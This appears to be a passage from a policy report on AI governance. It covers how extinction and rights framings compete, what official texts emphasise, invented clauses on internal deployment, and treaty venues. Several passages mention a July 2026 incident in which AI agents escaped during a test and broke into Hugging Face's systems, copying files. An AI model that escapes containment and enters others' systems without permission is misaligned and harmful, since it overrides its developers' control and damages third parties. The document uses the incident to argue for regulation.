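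The closest evidence on policymakers comes from a field experiment by Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices and recorded who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the organisation. Stories raised engagement by 34%, and expert information raised it by 28%. One story, described in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators were as interested in ethical issues like this as in competition with China.

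This suggests that an identifiable victim can hold a legislator's attention even against a geopolitical rivalry. But the emails went out in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and none of the frames was about extinction. Clicks are also weak evidence of how legislators would vote. Nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment on whether warnings of catastrophe make legislators less willing to act on discrimination.

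People who want rules on catastrophic risk also have a reason not to rely on talk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such talk has failed to mobilise the public in a sustained way, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. Yet even Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which considers extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely, accepts that discussing it draws policymakers' attention to AI safety.

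### What thirteen official texts emphasise

If extinction dominated official thinking about AI, it should feature prominently in government documents. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 13 documents that EU and other international bodies published between January 2018 and August 2025. A legal researcher read six of them and identified 75 important concepts by hand. The team also analysed all 13 with BERTopic, a program that finds groups of related sentences and the words typical of each group, and two team members named the groups. Together, the two methods produced 157 different concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes covering AI's technical features, uses, risks and governance.

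None of the ten themes is specifically about catastrophic risk or loss of control. The team's examples under risks and harms are discrimination, confidentiality, democracy and human dignity. The team identifies the environment as a neglected subject but does not discuss catastrophic risk as a gap. This is surprising because one of the 13 documents was the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of a model. The subject may still be among the 157 concepts, which the paper does not list in full, but it was not common enough to form a theme.

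The choice of documents explains part of this result. Eight of the 13 came from EU bodies, and five from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. The team did not include the AI summit declarations, the G7's code or any American state law, where governments have written most about frontier models. The results therefore describe the priorities of long-established organisations, especially the EU, better than those of governments in general. The paper is also inconsistent about which six documents the researcher read by hand. The text lists the UN's report, but the results table lists the Council of Europe's convention instead.

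Over time, the EU's documents shifted their focus from ethical principles to compliance, risk management and technical requirements, with less emphasis on accountability. This fits Kaminski's account of what happens when lawmakers treat harms as risks.

Golpayegani and colleagues also argue that some harms, such as damage to democracy, are too poorly understood to leave to individual organisations. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to catastrophic risk, yet most current rules let developers choose their own thresholds for it.

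### One rule on internal deployment, written three ways

The following clauses are invented. A rights-based drafter might regulate a developer's internal use of its models like this:

> A developer that uses an AI model internally to make or inform a decision about a person shall tell that person, and a human shall review the decision on request. Anyone whose rights the internal use violates may seek compensation in court.

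A safety-based drafter might write:

> Before using a frontier model internally, a developer shall test it for the dangerous capabilities listed in the annex. If the model reaches a threshold in the annex, the developer shall not use it until the regulator has approved its safeguards.

The rights-based clause works well if the developer uses an unreleased model to rank its own job applicants. It does nothing about a pathogen model that stays in the laboratory, because the model has not yet affected anyone. The safety-based clause works well for the pathogen model but does nothing for the job applicants. It also treats testing as a step before use, and so does not cover harm that occurs during testing. In July the agents escaped during a test, which means OpenAI could have followed this clause exactly and still exposed Hugging Face to the attack.

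A hybrid needs more than the two clauses put together:

> (1) Before using a frontier model internally, a developer shall test it for the listed capabilities, and an evaluator selected by the regulator shall have access to the model and the results. (2) The regulator shall publish the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer shall not use it until the regulator has approved its safeguards. (3) During testing and use, the developer shall prevent the model from entering other people's systems without permission. If the model enters one, the developer shall notify the owner and the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, even if no one is hurt. (4) A developer that uses the model to make or inform a decision about a person shall tell that person and provide human review on request. Anyone harmed by the testing or use may seek compensation, even if the developer complied with (1) to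 (3). (5) Any monitoring of people to meet these duties, including at a government's request, shall be necessary and proportionate, and the people monitored may challenge it in court.

| Case | Rights-based clause | Safety-based clause | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pathogen model stays in the laboratory | No duty until it affects someone | Tests, then no use without approved safeguards | The same, with an independent evaluator |
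| An unreleased model ranks the developer's job applicants | Notice, human review and compensation | Capability tests only | Capability tests, notice, human review and compensation |
| Agents escape a test and copy a company's files | Compensation, if a court finds that they violated a right | No duty, because the model is still in testing | Containment, notice within 72 hours and compensation |
| A government asks the developer to read its staff's messages for signs of theft | Compensation, if a court finds a violation | No limit | Necessity, proportionality and a right to challenge |

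The hybrid keeps the early trigger and the power to stop from the safety-based clause, and the notice, human review and compensation from the rights-based one. Paragraph 5 adds limits on monitoring, which neither of the shorter clauses contains. Supporters of the hybrid would not have to agree on which danger matters most. Bajgar and Horenovsky similarly argue that people can support human rights for different religious, ethical or political reasons as long as they agree on the protections.

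It would also face more opposition than either of the shorter clauses. Security agencies would probably demand an exemption from paragraph 5. Developers would object that paragraph 4 makes them pay for accidents during tests that the law itself requires. Without paragraph 4, though, a company like Hugging Face might have to bear the cost of someone else's experiment. And because paragraph 1 requires the tests, a developer couldn't avoid liability by testing less. A warning under paragraph 3 could reveal a weakness to attackers, so the developer should be able to omit technical details from its notice to the owner and give them only to the regulator.

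The regulator would still have to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much. Paragraph 2 makes the threshold public, so people outside the company could at least argue that it was too high.

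## Choosing a venue for a new rule on frontier models

Suppose a government wants a rule that requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before using them internally, and requires governments to tell one another about serious incidents. Before approaching any venue, the government should work out whose consent the rule needs, how binding it must be, how soon it must take effect and how anyone could verify compliance.

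### What the rule requires

The United States has to consent, because most of the leading developers and their computing power are there. China's consent is nearly as important, since Washington is unlikely to accept a limit that doesn't also bind its main rival. Britain matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and the EU because developers want its customers. Most other governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can suffer incidents, as Australia did, so they need to be part of the reporting scheme.

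Companies have no vote on a treaty, but as Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a few private firms decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Governments still have strong means of pressure, such as American export controls on chips. A rule that no company can follow in practice will fail, so drafters need developers' advice even if they ignore what developers want.

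The two duties need different legal force. Testing takes time while competitors advance, and developers would be most tempted to break a voluntary promise when a new model looked most valuable. The duty to test therefore has to be law in the countries where developers work. Governments could start sharing incident reports under a political promise, because each gains from the warnings it receives and can stop sending its own if the others cheat.

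Political promises are easy to abandon, however. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how negotiators removed most legal obligations from the Paris Agreement on climate change so that an American president could join without the Senate. The United States later withdrew anyway. Chesterman gives a similar example from AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

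Speed matters because AI agents improve so quickly that a rule that takes five years to make would apply to systems its drafters had never seen. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres set governments a 12-month target on 24 November 2026.

### How anyone could check compliance

States rarely accept burdensome limits if they cannot tell whether their rivals are cheating. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works in which verification is a dominant theme. Because software is easy to copy and hide, several of these works propose monitoring advanced chips, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. The concentrated supply chain for chips makes this easier, but chips emit no radiation to detect. Controlling chips also does little once a developer has released a model's weights.

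Chip monitoring could reveal a large training run, but not whether the developer tested the resulting model before its staff began to use it. To check this, a national regulator would need access to the model and the test records, and foreign governments would need a reason to trust the regulator. Governments could, for example, agree on a list of evaluators from several countries and let each regulator choose from it.

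Incident reports are easier to verify in some cases. A victim abroad may discover a breach itself, as Hugging Face did, and its government will then know that no warning came. An escape confined to the developer's own network provides no such evidence. In a study included in Hatz's review, Ding examined American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A short notice that an incident has occurred reveals much less than a joint inspection, so governments that distrust each other could begin with notices.

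### Four routes

A protocol to the Council of Europe's convention could use the convention's agreed definitions and, once the convention is in force, its Conference of the Parties. But the United States has not ratified the convention, and China could join only by unanimous invitation. The protocol would also have to override the convention's exemption for research. If its drafters began in January 2027 and took as long as the convention's drafters did, they would have a text in February 2029, which states would then have to ratify.

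The General Assembly could open negotiations on a treaty by majority vote. It would need a new mandate, because the annual Dialogue is a "non-negotiating format", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Every country could take part, which suits incident reporting. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight. Trump told the same meeting that he rejected any "globalist scheme".

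UN talks on autonomous weapons show how long this route can take. A UN weapons convention took up the subject in 2014. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Activists said most governments supported work towards a treaty, and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The Assembly could outvote such opponents but could not make them comply.

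Smaller groups can write more demanding texts. EuroZprávy.cz's *Skupina 22 zemí přijala v OSN deklaraci o regulaci umělé inteligence* describes a declaration that 22 states issued in September 2026, which the leaders of Finland and Norway initiated. The signatories want compulsory tests before developers put models into operation, audits by independent experts with sufficient access, and an exchange of information about serious incidents. This is almost the rule in question, although "operation" might not include internal use. Germany's chancellor backed the declaration, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, so it covers few if any frontier developers.

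A small group could also start with the governments that host the developers. The United States and China already plan a channel for AI incidents. Both belong to the G20, as does the EU, and Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei asked for common testing standards and an international system for reporting serious incidents. China's ambassador wanted emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The American representative supported only sharing best practices, which might allow an exchange of incident notices but not a duty to test.

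Under the fourth route, legislators in several places pass matching laws and regulators recognise one another's tests. A developer that passed an approved test in Brussels would not have to repeat it in Sacramento. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that economic and security interests may eventually produce a deeper consensus on compatible rules, and that countries good at mutual recognition could gain influence. The EU would have to make clear that its testing duty covers internal deployment. California would need minimum tests and a definition of incidents that does not usually require an injury. Regulators could enforce such laws against companies directly, but the laws would not oblige any government to warn another. Congress could override the state laws, and China would have to legislate separately.

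The table counts months from the mandate, or the nearest equivalent, to an agreed text, and from there to legal effect.

| Text | Counted from | Months to text | Months from text to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Revival of talks, summer 2026 | Under 4 | None; a political statement |
| Seoul company commitments | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 6 | None; voluntary |
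| UN resolution on the Panel and Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | 11 | Immediate within the UN; no duty on developers |
| OECD Recommendation | Decision to form an expert group, May 2018 | 12 | None; a political commitment |
| California SB 53 | Veto of an earlier bill, September 2024 | 12 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Drafting committee's first meeting, April 2022 | 25 | Over 30 so far; not in force |
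| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 38 | 14 to the duties on general-purpose models, 26 to enforcement |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | First place on the agenda, 2014 | Over 140 so far; no text | None |

The starting points are not fully comparable, and SB 53 benefited from work on the failed bill, but it is the only text in the table that put a duty on developers within two years. Older treaties show that speed also depends on the number of parties. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force.

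A combination of routes is probably best for this rule. The EU and the American states could add the testing duty to laws they already have. The United States, China, Britain and the EU could agree a short political text on incident notices, open to other countries. They should promise to warn any affected government, whether or not it has joined, because otherwise a country in Australia's position might again hear nothing for months. The greatest weakness of this combination is that Chinese developers would remain free of the testing duty until China passed its own law.

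### One central body or many

AI governance is already what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. The Center on International Cooperation cites a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues asked whether governments should replace such a regime complex with one central organisation, and looked for evidence in the history of trade, environmental and security agreements.

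The case for a central body is that it would have more power and cost countries less to take part in. The World Trade Organization has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance has no comparable body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to resolve the contradiction. Having many separate bodies also favours rich countries, which can afford to send experts to every meeting.

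A central body is slow to create and can be hard to change. It is also easier for companies to influence because they can focus on one organisation, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. This danger is serious for AI because companies hold so much of the expertise. A central body must also choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many, whereas separate agreements let a major power accept one duty and refuse another.

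A patchwork of international bodies allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body will give it the result it wants. Rich countries, for example, moved the dispute over intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners can use the same tactic. When talks on landmines stalled, supporters of a ban negotiated the Ottawa Treaty elsewhere.

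Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. Without choosing between the two, they proposed monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate and fill gaps. Those bodies have since coordinated fairly well, as the EU and the Council of Europe both borrowed the OECD's definition of AI. They have filled gaps poorly, because no international text clearly required anyone to warn the victims of the July 2026 incident. This supports centralising one narrow task, such as maintaining a common incident form and a list of contacts in every government, before building a large agency.

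*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises the more basic objection that strategically important AI has no regime complex, because rival powers lack shared norms, transparency and ways to verify each other's claims. The planned incident channel between the United States and China is a small counterexample, but it will remain a weak one until the two governments define what counts as an incident.

### What the nuclear precedent shows

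Many proposals for a central body imitate the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The organisers of the 22-state declaration want an institute of this kind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) offers four models: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access, and a joint safety research project. The UN's scientific panel already does much of what the commission would do. The testing rule needs the standard-setting organisation, which does not exist yet.

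Most of the works in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Inspectors can count nuclear material more easily than they can find software, private companies lead AI development, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Governments agreed after Hiroshima that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but they have no such agreement about AI.

The nuclear analogy is more useful for judging when rivals will cooperate. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz discusses, argues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from stopping the spread of weapons. By the same logic, China will probably refuse a testing rule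 that lets American officials inspect Chinese models but doesn't let Chinese officials inspect American ones. Incident notices have better prospects because either country's AI agents could damage the other.

Chesterman believes major new international institutions require a crisis, and points to the two world wars and Hiroshima. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol shows swift action is sometimes possible. Hatz draws a related lesson from the years after 1944, when the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made radical proposals respectable. The Hugging Face breach was much less shocking, though the organisers of the 22-state declaration cited it as a warning. A government that wants the testing rule should have a complete draft ready before a worse accident happens, because other governments may suddenly be willing to read it afterwards.

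However, there are few historical cases, and none shows what would have happened under a different plan. Nuclear history also offers little guidance on internal deployment, because a company can use a frontier model to write its own software, and nuclear weapons have no comparable use.

### The red lines call and other proposals

During the General Assembly's session in September 2025, scientists, former politicians and campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They want governments to agree on absolute limits, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, OpenAI's chief scientist and several leading Chinese researchers.

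The organisers give examples without endorsing any particular list. Some concern how people use AI, such as mass surveillance or letting AI launch nuclear weapons, while others concern what AI systems themselves do, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These examples combine rights-based and safety-based aims, which may explain their wide support. But governments that would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons may want to keep their surveillance systems. The organisers also say that all UNESCO members have adopted the limit on mass surveillance, although the recommendation containing it is not binding.

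The deadline allowed about 15 months. The OECD wrote a non-binding text in 12 months, but the Council of Europe needed 25 just to write the text of a treaty, so the schedule was realistic for a political declaration but not for an agreement with enforcement. No such agreement existed by late November 2026. The 22-state declaration came closest in substance, but it did not include the two countries whose consent matters most.

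A red line also depends on someone finding out that a model is about to cross it. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of dialogues between scientists, puts the burden on developers to show that they will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The duty to test before internal deployment would supply part of that evidence. This duty is also easier to agree on than a red line, because governments can agree to require a test before they decide which results should stop a model.

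Treaty proposals face the same choice between breadth and precision. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a framework convention on AI. Such a treaty could secure general duties first and leave testing to a later protocol, the same sequence governments used to protect the ozone layer. This works if the protocol follows quickly, but the Council of Europe has not yet started a protocol to its own AI convention. The Center on International Cooperation proposes putting a framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, in the first of six annexes to a UN roadmap. Governments could negotiate that annex first so that disputes over computing power or elections do not delay it.

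### Recurring failures and their early signs

Negotiators often narrow a rule so that more states will sign it. From one draft to the next, they may replace a duty on developers with a duty on governments to "address" a risk, or widen an exemption, as happened with military AI at the UN. The Council of Europe made this kind of concession on private companies. After each draft of the testing rule, its sponsor should check whether a developer could still use an untested model internally without breaking the rule.

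Signatures can also hide a lack of ratifications. Armenia's foreign minister signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in January 2026, almost 17 months after it opened for signature (Report, *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention*, 2026). By late October, only the EU had ratified it. When a government signs, journalists and members of parliament should ask which law it will change and when parliament will vote. If the government has answered neither question a year later, it probably has no plan to ratify soon.

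A government that prefers the weakest forum usually praises a rule's aim instead of opposing the rule openly, then proposes to discuss it in another body, usually one that cannot bind anyone or that needs unanimity. Cihon and colleagues note that governments sometimes do this to satisfy voters at home. A government can also help create a rival organisation with friendlier rules. Guey and colleagues call this "competitive regime creation" and see China's World AI Cooperation Organization as an example. To limit these tactics, the rule's sponsor can ask governments to endorse its text before they discuss where to adopt it.

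Summits fail differently, because a new host can change the agenda without rejecting anything. Chesterman reports that many people at the Paris summit thought it was more like an AI trade show than a forum on managing AI. The first sign of such a change is a programme that omits work the previous summit left unfinished, such as the risk thresholds from Seoul. Governments can limit the damage by assigning the technical work to the network of government testers, which continues regardless of who hosts the next summit.
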